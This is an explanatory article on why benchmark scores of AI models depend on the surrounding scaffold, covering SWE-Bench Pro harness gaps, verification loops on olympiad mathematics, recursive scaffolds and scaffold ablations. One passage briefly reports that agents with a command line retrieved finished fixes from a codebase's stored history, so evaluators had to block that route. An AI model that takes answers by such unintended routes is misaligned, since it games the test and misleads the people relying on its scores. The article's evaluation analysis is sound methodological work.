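# Why testing AI models in isolation can miss what they can do in use

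## What does a test of an AI model on its own measure?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Developers and buyers compare these models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a large program, the network runs inside other software that gives it instructions, carries out its commands and feeds the results back. The score therefore measures the network and that software together.

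*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from the data company Scale AI. The same network scored 45.9% in Scale's standard software and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. On the benchmark's 731 public tasks, that gap would be about 70 tasks.

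The lower figure is well documented. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard gives 45.89%, plus or minus 3.6 points. The higher one is less certain because Quesma (2026), a company that checked a different entry in the same ranking, marks it as self-reported. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports that the same model scored 49.75% on the same tasks in Claude Code, 50.21% in Cursor, a rival product, and 51.80% in Auggie, which Joobandi's company sells. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the model scored 51.4% with only a command line. A difference of four to six points is therefore better supported than one of 9.5.

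### One run from task to score

A model is the trained network alone, with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. A tool is anything outside the network that it can use, such as a web search or a command line. The model can only write a request for a tool, and other software has to carry out the request.

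That other software is called the scaffold. It calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when the run ends. Many papers call it a "harness" instead. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, though it acknowledges that usage varies. A model inside a scaffold that lets it act over many steps is called an agent. The token budget is the maximum amount of text the model may process on one task, measured in word fragments called tokens.

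To build a SWE-Bench Pro task, Scale takes two consecutive versions of a real codebase, where the later version fixes a bug or adds a feature. It keeps the tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one, along with tests that pass on both. Human experts then write a problem statement and a list of requirements. One of these tasks, which Joobandi describes, concerns the way Ansible, a program for administering servers, handles a password-protection method called BCrypt. A run on it goes roughly like this:

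1. The scaffold assembles the first prompt. The benchmark supplies the task description; the scaffold adds general instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model writes a reply, for example a request to search the codebase for "bcrypt".
3. The scaffold parses the reply. If the request is malformed, the scaffold may repair it, return an error message or simply waste the turn.
4. The scaffold runs the search and controls how much of the result the model sees, and in what order.
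5. The model picks its next action from what it has seen. On this task a plain text search turned up high-level functions, and by Joobandi's account most agents stopped there. The fix belonged in a low-level utility function, which Auggie found because its scaffold indexes code by meaning.
6. The scaffold shortens or summarises the record of the run once it grows too long for the model to take in. The model has no access to whatever the summary leaves out.
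7. The scaffold repeats the cycle until the model declares the work finished or the run hits a limit. Scale allowed most models 250 turns and some only 50.
8. The scaffold may insist on a check, such as running the existing tests, before it accepts the answer.
9. The benchmark's grading program runs both groups of tests on the changed code. The task counts as solved only if all of them pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

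The model controls steps 2 and 5, the benchmark controls step 9, and the scaffold controls the rest. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations, managing context, running the control loop, executing actions, storing state, and verifying results. Step 4 alone involves at least two of them. Under the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, any evaluation of an agent evaluates the scaffold and model together.

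### What readers take the number to mean

Zhang and colleagues point out that people read the same score as a property of the model, a sign of progress in the field, and a property of the agent.

Even Scale's standard table mixes scaffolds. Its top entry, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, scored 61.5% in a scaffold called mini-swe-agent, while the Claude Opus 4.5 entry, at 45.9%, did not use it. Some of the 15.6-point lead is surely due to the model, but the table doesn't show how much, so someone choosing between models can't read 45.9% as a fact about Opus 4.5 alone.

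A rise in scores over time is also hard to credit to better models alone, because scaffolds and budgets change too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* records a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months, a period in which all three changed. Scale Labs lists GPT-5 at 23.3% in its launch results and at 41.78%, on a high reasoning setting, in its later table. Epoch AI's page for *SWE-bench Verified*, an older benchmark of the same family, says that the institute substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a jump in scores around that date need not come from the models. The problem remains at higher scores. In its autumn 2026 listing, Morph, a vendor of coding tools, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%, a figure reported by the model's developer, while the best result on Scale's table is still 61.5%.

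A buyer is more justified in reading the score as a forecast for the particular agent tested. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the only well-defined reading, because that agent is something a buyer could deploy. The 55.4% still misleads a firm that then puts the model into a thin scaffold of its own.

### Effective capability as a maximum

Let $S(M, H, b, T)$ be the average score that model $M$ would get over many runs in scaffold $H$, with budget $b$, on the set of tasks $T$. Zhang and colleagues write the score as a function of model and scaffold only. The notation here also includes budget and tasks because evaluators change them as well.

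Effective capability is what a model achieves in a stated arrangement of scaffold, tools, budget and users. Usually the question is what some particular user could get out of the model. If $A_u$ is the set of arrangements that user $u$ could realistically build, the answer is

$$C_u(M, T) = \max_{(H,b) \in A_u} S(M, H, b, T).$$

Elicitation is the search for the arrangement that reaches this maximum, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the maximum and the score an evaluator measured. The word "realistically" matters because, with no restriction on $A_u$, the maximum would trivially be 100%, since a scaffold could contain the solutions or pass every task to a human engineer. The set also differs between users, because a software company can build and pay for arrangements that a hobbyist can't.

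Because $C_u$ is a maximum over the arrangements a user could build, the true average score of any one of them is a lower bound on $C_u$. Further tests can raise this bound but can't lower it. For Opus 4.5, Scale's run puts the bound near 46%. Joobandi's run in Auggie raises it to about 52%, at least for people who can buy Auggie, but neither run gives an upper bound.

The argument is about true averages, but evaluators only have measured scores, which depend partly on luck. With 731 tasks and a success rate of 45.9%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.459 \times 0.541 / 731}$, or 1.84 percentage points, and 1.96 times that gives Scale's margin of 3.6. For the difference between two independent runs of this size, the margin is about 5.1 points (probably somewhat less when both use the same tasks). The 3.9 points between Scale's run and Joobandi's Claude Code run could therefore be chance, but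 a 9.5-point gap is too large for that. Luck inflates the score more when an evaluator tries twenty scaffolds and reports the best result, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. A fresh run of the winning scaffold corrects for this.

Contamination can also raise a score above what the model would achieve on new work. It occurs when the tasks or their solutions were in the training data, so the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as a reason for abandoning that benchmark. Answers can also leak through the test environment. CAIS found that agents with a command line could retrieve the finished fix from a codebase's stored history, so it had to hide the history and block access to the code-hosting site GitHub.

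Faulty scoring can also distort results. After an audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Some of the faults lower scores. In one task, the instructions show a line that begins with one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Anthropic describes a similar case from a customer-service benchmark, where Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better, but failed the task as written. With faults like these, the score is still a lower bound on what the model can do, but it is lower than it should be. Tests that check too little raise scores, because incomplete fixes pass. This was the label OpenAI's human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and its automated review applied it to 4.1%. According to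 Morph, Scale released a validated set of 642 tasks in September 2026.

### Why the parts do not add up

The value of one part of an AI system can depend on which other parts are present, which statisticians call interaction. When it does, an evaluator can't work out how well the whole system performs by measuring the model, each tool and each increase in budget separately and adding up the gains.

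In an invented example, an agent solves 40 out of 100 tasks. A better search tool alone raises that to 42, because the agent finds the right files but runs out of token budget before it can read them. A larger budget alone raises it to 43, because the agent uses the extra tokens to read the wrong files. Adding the two gains gives 45, but the real result with both changes could easily be 55, which no test of either change alone would have revealed. Two changes can also produce less than the sum of their gains when they fix the same weakness.

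In runs by CAIS, moving from a bare command line to Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.5% to 54.7%, and raised the score of GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, from 37.4% to 52.1%. The larger model's lead shrank from 13.1 points to 2.6. Rankings can even flip. In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in a minimal scaffold and lost to it by 2 in a fuller one, though the experiment used only 100 tasks, so the flip may be noise.

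### Where the concern came from

Researchers noticed early that a language model's score depends on how they present the task. In 2020 they found that a few solved examples in the prompt improved the answers of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In 2022 they found that asking models to reason step by step helped with arithmetic and logic. In spring 2023 a program called AutoGPT had GPT-4 repeatedly set itself sub-tasks and carry them out, and like the earlier techniques, it did not change the underlying network.

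Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on one scale. They called the techniques post-training enhancements and sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short round of further training, which does alter the weights). Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing $C$ reaches performance $p$ on a benchmark, and the same model with an enhancement reaches $p^*$. If an unenhanced model would need training computing $C'$ to reach $p^*$, the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved performance on that benchmark as much as using five times the training computing would.

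| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools | over 20 on factual, arithmetic and date questions; no significant gain on translation | about the same |
| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | about 9 on some mathematics benchmarks, less on others | up to 10 times |
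| A verifier that rates 100 candidate solutions | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| LATS: an agent that searches through a tree of possible actions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | about 80 times |

Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated were above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many more people could afford to enhance a model than to train one. Davidson and colleagues concluded that evaluators should use the best available enhancements when they test for dangerous abilities, and should still treat the result as a lower bound, since somebody may find a better enhancement later. They also suggested a safety buffer, in which developers would introduce protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous.

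The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published results. Many of the comparisons involve models whose developers had not made the best use of their training compute, which biases the estimates, and two of the 13 estimates compare models from different families. The inventors of a technique also tend to publish results for the benchmarks on which it does well. One method of estimation gave a gain of 1,200,000 for a combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark, which the team considered implausible. A high figure can also simply mean that extra training does little for that benchmark. The team suspected that the gain from several enhancements together falls well short of the product of the separate gains, but had too little data to check.

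For agents, this ratio often cannot be calculated. No bare model can execute a program or browse the web, however much computing goes into its training, so $C'$ does not exist for a task that requires either.

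## How can a model in a scaffold do what the model alone cannot?

A scaffold can help a model even without giving it any tools. Software that only calls the same model repeatedly and controls the input to each call has more than doubled models' scores on olympiad mathematics.

### Catching errors and trying again

Take a task of 20 steps in which a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the whole task correctly in only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of runs. Now let the scaffold test every step with a checker that catches 90% of errors, and let the model redo a rejected step once. A step comes out right if the first attempt is right, or if the first attempt is wrong, the checker notices, and the second attempt is right:

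$$0.95 + (0.05 \times 0.90 \times 0.95) = 0.99275.$$

Over 20 steps this gives $0.99275^{20}$, or about 86%, although the model is no better at any single step than before.

The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and that the checker never rejects a correct step. The assumption about second attempts matters most, because a model that misunderstood something will often make the same mistake again. If only half of second attempts succeed, the figure drops from 86% to 57%. If the checker also rejects 10% of correct steps, the figure falls only to 79%, because the model usually gets the step right again. Unlimited retries would raise the 86% only to 90%, because the checker would still miss some errors.

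The timing of the check matters too. If the same checker checks only the finished result, and the model may redo the entire task once, about 57% of runs succeed and the average run takes about 32 steps instead of 21.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop of this kind built for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition with six problems that each require a full proof. The model first writes a solution, following instructions to prioritise rigour over reaching an answer. The scaffold then returns the draft to the model with a prompt to improve it. This helps partly because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens for reasoning in one call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft.

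Next, the scaffold instructs the same model to act as an examiner. The model checks the proof line by line and lists the faults, separating critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification. An optional further call removes mistaken complaints from the list. The model revises its proof using the list, and the scaffold sends the new version back to the examiner. A proof has to pass the examiner five times before the scaffold accepts it. Huang and Yang switched off web search, code and all other tools.

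The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 or OpenAI's GPT-5. Huang and Yang report this as 85.7%, which matches 36 of the 42 available points. The baseline scores for the same models, in that order, were 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. They come from MathArena, an independent project that tests models on recent competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick the best one for human graders, so the baseline already included many independent attempts. But the comparison doesn't control for the amount of computing, because Huang and Yang ran their loop an unstated number of times on each problem.

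Requiring a proof to pass five checks in a row catches more errors but also rejects more sound proofs. If each check independently caught 90% of errors, only one error in 100,000 would survive all five. The real figure must be much worse, since the examiner is the same network as the author and probably shares some of its blind spots. With a 10% false-alarm rate per check, a sound proof would pass all five only 59% of the time. Huang and Yang did not measure these rates, but they observed that the examiner seldom missed critical errors and sometimes objected to steps that a mathematician would find obvious. The loop can tolerate such objections because the model rewrites the passage and tries again.

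All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini's attempt rested on a false claim about where tiles can lie on a grid, and checking cannot supply an idea that the model never has. On two other problems, Huang and Yang at first gave Gemini a hint to try induction or analytic geometry. When they later removed the hints, the loop still solved both problems but used more computation.

Better evidence comes from a contest for university students held after Huang and Yang had published their code, so nobody could have tuned the loop to its problems. MathArena, an outside group, chose the contest and did the grading. It scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.7% alone, which would have ranked 92nd among 434 human entrants, and at 94.5% with Huang and Yang's code, which would have ranked third.

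Later systems kept the basic design. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers trained separate networks to write proofs, to check them and to check the checker. It also describes Aletheia, which runs Google's Gemini Deep Think in a loop of generator, verifier and reviser. Aletheia extended the method from olympiad problems to research mathematics.

### Keeping track of a long search

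A checker improves steps that the model could already take, but a scaffold can also combine many small answers into a different kind of result. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) study an especially clear case in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. Their imagined model can answer only whether a direct one-way link runs from one given point in a network to another. A search program calls the model and keeps a list of the points the search has reached.

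Say the points are A to F, the links are A→B, A→C, C→D and D→F, and the task is to get from A to F.

1. The program puts A on its list and asks the model about links from A to each of the other five points. The model answers yes for B and C, and the program adds them.
2. The program asks about links from B and C to the three points it has not reached yet. The only yes is C→D, so it adds D.
3. The program asks about links from D to E and F. The model answers yes for F, so a route exists. If the program has noted how it reached each point, it can read off A→C→D→F.

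This took 13 questions. In general, a network of $N$ points needs at most $N^2$ questions and about $3N$ bits of memory, or up to a million questions and roughly 3,000 bits for 1,000 points. Each question gives the model only one pair of points, so testing it on such pairs would not show that the combined system can find routes.

Gai and colleagues prove that models of a certain class can't learn to do the whole search internally, provided that a standard conjecture is true. Current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do a vast amount of work in parallel, but the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the input. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, given gates that can take a majority vote. Earlier researchers had shown that, under standard assumptions about numerical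 precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve any problem outside TC⁰.

Deciding whether a route exists belongs to a different class, NL, which covers the problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. It is one of the hardest problems in NL, meaning that a very shallow circuit can translate any other NL problem into a question about routes. If a transformer could answer every route question, combining it with these circuits would solve every problem in NL, and all of NL would lie inside TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that NL does not lie inside TC⁰, and Gai and colleagues assume this without proving it.

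Writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought, gives a model extra stages because each new token goes back in as input. Gai and colleagues show that a short chain, one whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, doesn't get around the obstacle. There are few enough possible chains of that length that a circuit could try them all side by side. For example, a table of links between 1,000 points has a million entries, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are only about a million chains of 20 symbols.

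A scaffold's advantage can disappear when the model writes out more steps itself. In one of the team's experiments, a small transformer learned to write out part of a 20-step calculation in modular arithmetic. Its accuracy without a scaffold jumped when the training examples showed 19 steps instead of 18, and with 19 or more it matched the scaffolded version. The proof does not apply directly to current reasoning models, because they often write thousands of tokens. It also concerns arbitrarily large networks of points, and a big enough transformer might handle every network that matters in practice.

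The search program performs all the clever steps here, and a simple lookup table could replace the model. The proof therefore shows only that a system can have an ability its model lacks, and gives no reason to think that the model has hidden abilities.

In distillation, developers train a model on the written record of a scaffold's runs, hoping it will learn to do the same in a single pass. Gai and colleagues tried this on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba with 1.7 billion weights. In their scaffold, the model writes 64 separate solutions, then merges them in groups of four, repeating this until one is left, for a total of 85 calls. The model solved about 31% of the test problems alone and 43.6% in the scaffold. When it was trained on the scaffold's transcripts, its score without the scaffold levelled off near 36%.

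More transcripts, longer training and different mixtures of data did not close the gap. Giving the student more adjustable weights within the same network added at most 2.2 points. A student with 4 billion weights overtook the scaffolded small model, which is consistent with the smaller network lacking capacity. But the result isn't decisive, because a 4-billion-weight model is better at mathematics to begin with. The transcripts of large trees are also very long, which makes them hard to learn from for reasons largely unrelated to capacity.

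In smaller experiments on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box through a maze, with one search method the largest student models outperformed the scaffold they had learned from. With the other method, students up to eight times the size of the scaffold's own model came closer but still fell short.

Simple scaffolds don't help every model either. Gai and colleagues put QED-Nano, a 4-billion-weight model trained specifically to write olympiad proofs, into the same kind of tree. They found no clear gain over a single call with five to seven calls, and a clear gain only with 40. An evaluator who had tried only the small trees might well have concluded that scaffolding doesn't help this model.

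### Cutting a task into familiar pieces

Models become less accurate as their input grows, even when all of it fits into the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a scaffold that addresses this problem by keeping the user's text away from the model. Despite its name, a recursive language model is this scaffold together with an ordinary network.

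The scaffold stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for reading the rest. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces and can call another copy of the model on each piece, thousands of times if necessary, storing the answers in further variables. The top-level model sees only a short extract of what its code prints. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) reduces the idea to a simple rule, that a call opens a fresh context for a sub-problem and returns only the answer.

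Two of the tests show which parts of this design improve the results. In the first, a benchmark of 20 questions, the model has to classify every entry in a list and report all pairs of users who meet some condition. The input is about 32,000 tokens, far below GPT-5's limit of 272,000. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1. Storing the text outside the model and letting the model write code raised the score to 43.9. Adding calls to further models raised it to 58.0, and letting those models make calls of their own, three levels deep, raised it to 76.0.

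In the second test, the model must answer questions from 1,000 documents totalling at least six million tokens. GPT-5 alone can't process that much text and scored zero. The scaffold reached 88.0% without calls to further models and 91.3% with them, while OpenCode, an ordinary coding scaffold, reached 94.0% when given the documents in a file. Storing the documents outside the model therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain. The extra calls matter when every part of a text needs a judgement that code can't make.

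*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) offers an explanation. Networks are most reliable on "in-distribution" inputs, which resemble what they saw in training. In a typical scaffold, the record of the run keeps growing, so a long or unusual task produces long and unusual inputs. A scaffold that divides the task well can avoid this. The paper calls a run "locally in-distribution" if every call gets an input that the model can handle reliably, even though the task as a whole is new.

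To test the idea, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on short tasks, then measured its performance on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a scaffold, the model often did better on the short tasks, but its gains carried over poorly to the long ones. In the recursive scaffold, scores on the long tasks rose along with scores on the short ones, probably because the model had learned a procedure that also works on longer lists, such as splitting a list, labelling each piece and adding up the labels. Procedures also carried over between subjects. For example, training the model to find texts with a similar writing style helped it find similar mathematics problems.

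Without such training, the scaffold can lower a model's scores. Across eight benchmarks with long inputs, the 30-billion-weight model averaged 22.6 alone and 15.3 in the recursive scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and stronger model, averaged 30.5 alone and 46.1 in the scaffold. Further training on how to run the scaffold raised its average to 58.5, though this changes the weights and so produces a different model. The training tasks were also similar to the test. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them after seeing a separate part of each benchmark, and designed them so that a way of dividing the work that suits the benchmark would also solve the training tasks.

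Another of the team's experiments bears on the independence assumption in the reliability arithmetic. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab picked 87 tasks that the specially trained model solved 97.5% of the time and combined them into random sequences of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks were independent, the model should complete all four about 90% of the time ($0.975^4$), and more often with the second attempt that the rules allowed. It completed only 55.2% of the sequences. The 97.5% figure somewhat overstates the model's reliability, since the team selected tasks the model did well on, but most of the shortfall probably comes from working through all four tasks in one growing record. After training on examples in which the model solves one task and hands the rest to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 77.5%. Telling the model to do this without that training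 lowered its score from 55.2% to 47.2%.

### The LongCoT-mini case

LongCoT-mini is a benchmark of about 500 problems in five subjects. Each problem consists of sub-problems that depend on one another. Motwani and colleagues built the benchmark to show that models fail on such combinations even when they can solve the parts. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 38.7%, though newer models have since replaced it. They also found that recursive scaffolds usually lowered performance.

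Zhang and Khattab doubted that conclusion in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)* and ran GPT-5.2 in their own version of the scaffold. The total score rose to 50.6%, but the mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and the computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. Raymond Weitekamp had seen a similar pattern when he ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another version of the scaffold. The total score rose from 13.0% to 45.4%, but the mathematics score was only 6.3%.

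Zhang then read the records of the runs. In most failures, the model had written code that tried every possibility until it ran out of time and crashed the environment. In other runs, it had divided the problem sensibly and passed the parts to further calls, but rarely checked the answers that came back. Zhang asked Claude Code to study the records overnight, write advice for the model and run the benchmark again. The total rose to 65.6%.

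As a control, GPT-5.2 received similar advice without the scaffold. The table gives Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's figures for the percentage of problems solved in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Total | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with advice | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
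| Recursive scaffold | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive scaffold, with advice | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Advice raised the scaffolded model's total score by 15 points but lowered the bare model's by 10, so the effect of advice depends strongly on whether the model has the scaffold. Zhang and Khattab's explanation is that GPT-5.2 can understand a good plan but loses track when it has to carry it out in one long chain of thought.

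Mathematics is an exception that weakens the case for the scaffold: advice alone raised the score to 37.0%, compared with 32.0% for scaffold and advice together. In mathematics and computer science, the scaffold alone lowered the scores, and most of the gain from adding advice made up for that loss. With both, the scores in these two subjects are only about six points above those of the model alone, and with roughly 100 problems per subject, differences of that size could be due to chance.

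Logic and chess account for about four-fifths of the rise from 38.7% to 65.6%. Even without advice, the scaffold reached 86.7% on logic and 93.0% on chess, and a good part of this comes from its ability to write and run solver programs. GPT-5.2 alone could not run code. The comparison did not include a version with a code tool and the advice but no calls to further models, so it doesn't show how much the division of labour itself contributes.

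Another objection is that the advice supplies part of the solution. It describes the problems as graphs of dependent sub-problems and instructs the model to extract the graph, solve it layer by layer, check each answer before using it and avoid brute-force code. Finding such a plan is arguably most of what LongCoT-mini is meant to test. Claude Code also wrote the advice after studying failed runs on the same problems used for the final score, so some of the gain may not carry over to new problems.

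However, the advice contains no answers, was the same for all five subjects, and was written by another model with little human effort. The objection matters less for a company that has many problems of a known structure. Such a company could write similar advice, so 65.6% is a fair estimate of effective capability for that user, apart from the possible overfitting. But the score is too high as a measure of how well GPT-5.2 plans its own work on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

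### Are current models "mismanaged geniuses"?

In February 2026, the essay *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (Zhang, 2026) called existing models "severely underutilized". Two months later, *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026) argued that AI models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities. According to the paper, models can solve far more of the pieces of hard tasks than their results suggest, and the bottleneck is how people and software divide the work and combine the results.

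The university mathematics contest supports the hypothesis well. A fixed, general procedure raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5% without adding tools or mathematical knowledge, so the model must have been able to produce most of the missing proofs and recognise most of its own errors. LongCoT-mini supports the hypothesis less than the rise to 65.6% suggests, because much of that gain came with a new tool and even the best arrangement left 63% of the mathematics problems unsolved. Those failures could be due to poor management or to sub-problems that GPT-5.2 can't solve, and we can't tell which from the scores.

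Other results count against a broad reading. Three leading models failed to solve Problem 6 in the same loop that had solved the other five. The 30-billion-weight Qwen model did worse in the recursive scaffold than alone, so this scaffold did not reveal a hidden ability in it. In a recursive scaffold, the model also manages the work, so dividing a problem badly or forgetting to check an answer is as much a weakness of the model as of the people using it. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab had to change the weights of Qwen3.8-27B to make it a better manager.

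The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because its defenders can answer any failure by saying that a better arrangement exists but nobody has found it yet. It becomes testable if the arrangement is fixed in advance and then tried on new problems. The contest run did this. Zhang and Khattab could do the same by applying the advice from LongCoT-mini unchanged to the full LongCoT benchmark, which has 2,500 problems of the same structure.

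## How much does the scaffold change what the same model scores?

To measure a scaffold's effect, researchers must keep the model and the tasks fixed and change only the software around the model. Published scores seldom allow this comparison, because developers tend to test their own model in their own scaffold. Several experiments from 2026 do allow it, and the differences they found for a single model range from less than one percentage point to more than sixty.

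### Three scaffolds on the same questions

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds. GAIA is a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, with 466 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts per question. Starace registered the hypotheses publicly before collecting data.

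- In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it has an answer.
- In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model takes three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

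The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, and the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, all attempts | Gap, without faulty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
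| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The last column is there because a software fault distorted the Claude results. Anthropic's web-fetching service began returning an error code that its client software could not read, which ended the affected attempts. This spoiled 43 of Opus 4.7's 258 attempts in Planner-Actor-Rater and 53 in planner-then-executor, but none in ReAct. The gap for Opus is 14 points if the spoiled attempts count as failures and 28 if they are left out.

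Leaving out the affected runs means assuming they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which is probably too generous. The fault occurred in runs where the evaluation software had already removed earlier web addresses from the record. These are mostly long runs, which are more common on hard questions. The true gap is therefore likely to be between the two figures.

A bigger problem with attributing the gap to planning and rating is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct gave the models a web browser to control, while the other two gave them web search and a text editor. A scaffold includes its tools, so the whole gap is still an effect of the scaffold, but the tools may account for most of it. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools. Opus 4.7's scores with those two differed by only 4.3 points across all attempts and 1.3 points without the faulty ones,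 and either difference could be due to chance.

The same comparison, with the same tools and questions, does show an effect for two other models. Haiku 4.5 scored 20 points higher in Planner-Actor-Rater than in planner-then-executor, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points lower. The same change in the control loop can evidently help one model and hurt another.

The models' ranking also changed with the scaffold. Gemini beat Opus by almost 14 points in ReAct. When the faulty attempts are excluded, Opus led Gemini by 8.5 points in Planner-Actor-Rater and trailed it by 3.6 in planner-then-executor.

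More tool calls didn't mean better answers. At Level 2, the average attempt used 22 tool calls in ReAct, 9 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 in planner-then-executor. Gemini in planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination at this level and also the cheapest, at an estimated $0.23 per correct answer. An evaluator who tested Gemini only in ReAct would have paid more per correct answer and seen a score 17 points lower. It was also hard to predict which scaffold would suit which question. Starace had expected planning ahead to help most on questions with attached documents but found no such advantage, though only 16 questions had them.

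### Taking a scaffold apart

Comparing whole scaffolds can't show which part made the difference. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore built NanoHarness, a scaffold whose parts they could switch on separately. They started from mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line, and added one part at a time. They tested it on ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent gets a working program without its source code and must write a new one that behaves the same way.

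| Part added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools: separate commands to read, write, edit and find files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents: fresh copies of the model that study the original program, compare outputs and review the result | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression: shortening the record of the run when it grows long | −4.86 | −3.85 |
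| Planning: a to-do list that the model keeps up to date | small gain | small gain |
| Skills: written guides that the model loads when it needs them | gain | larger gain |
| General subagents: fresh copies of the model for design, coding, testing and other standard jobs | loss | loss |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

With the full scaffold switched on, Qwen3.7-Max rose from 42.88 to 50.25 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.14 to 51.35. Neither total follows from the results for each part alone. For Qwen, the gains from the two best parts add up to 10.48 points, more than the 7.37 that the full scaffold gained. Subtracting the loss from compression brings the sum down to 5.62, which is less than the full scaffold gained. Planning and skills would raise that sum a little and general subagents would lower it, but no simple rule for adding up the parts explains why a scaffold with two harmful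 parts gained more than any single part did alone.

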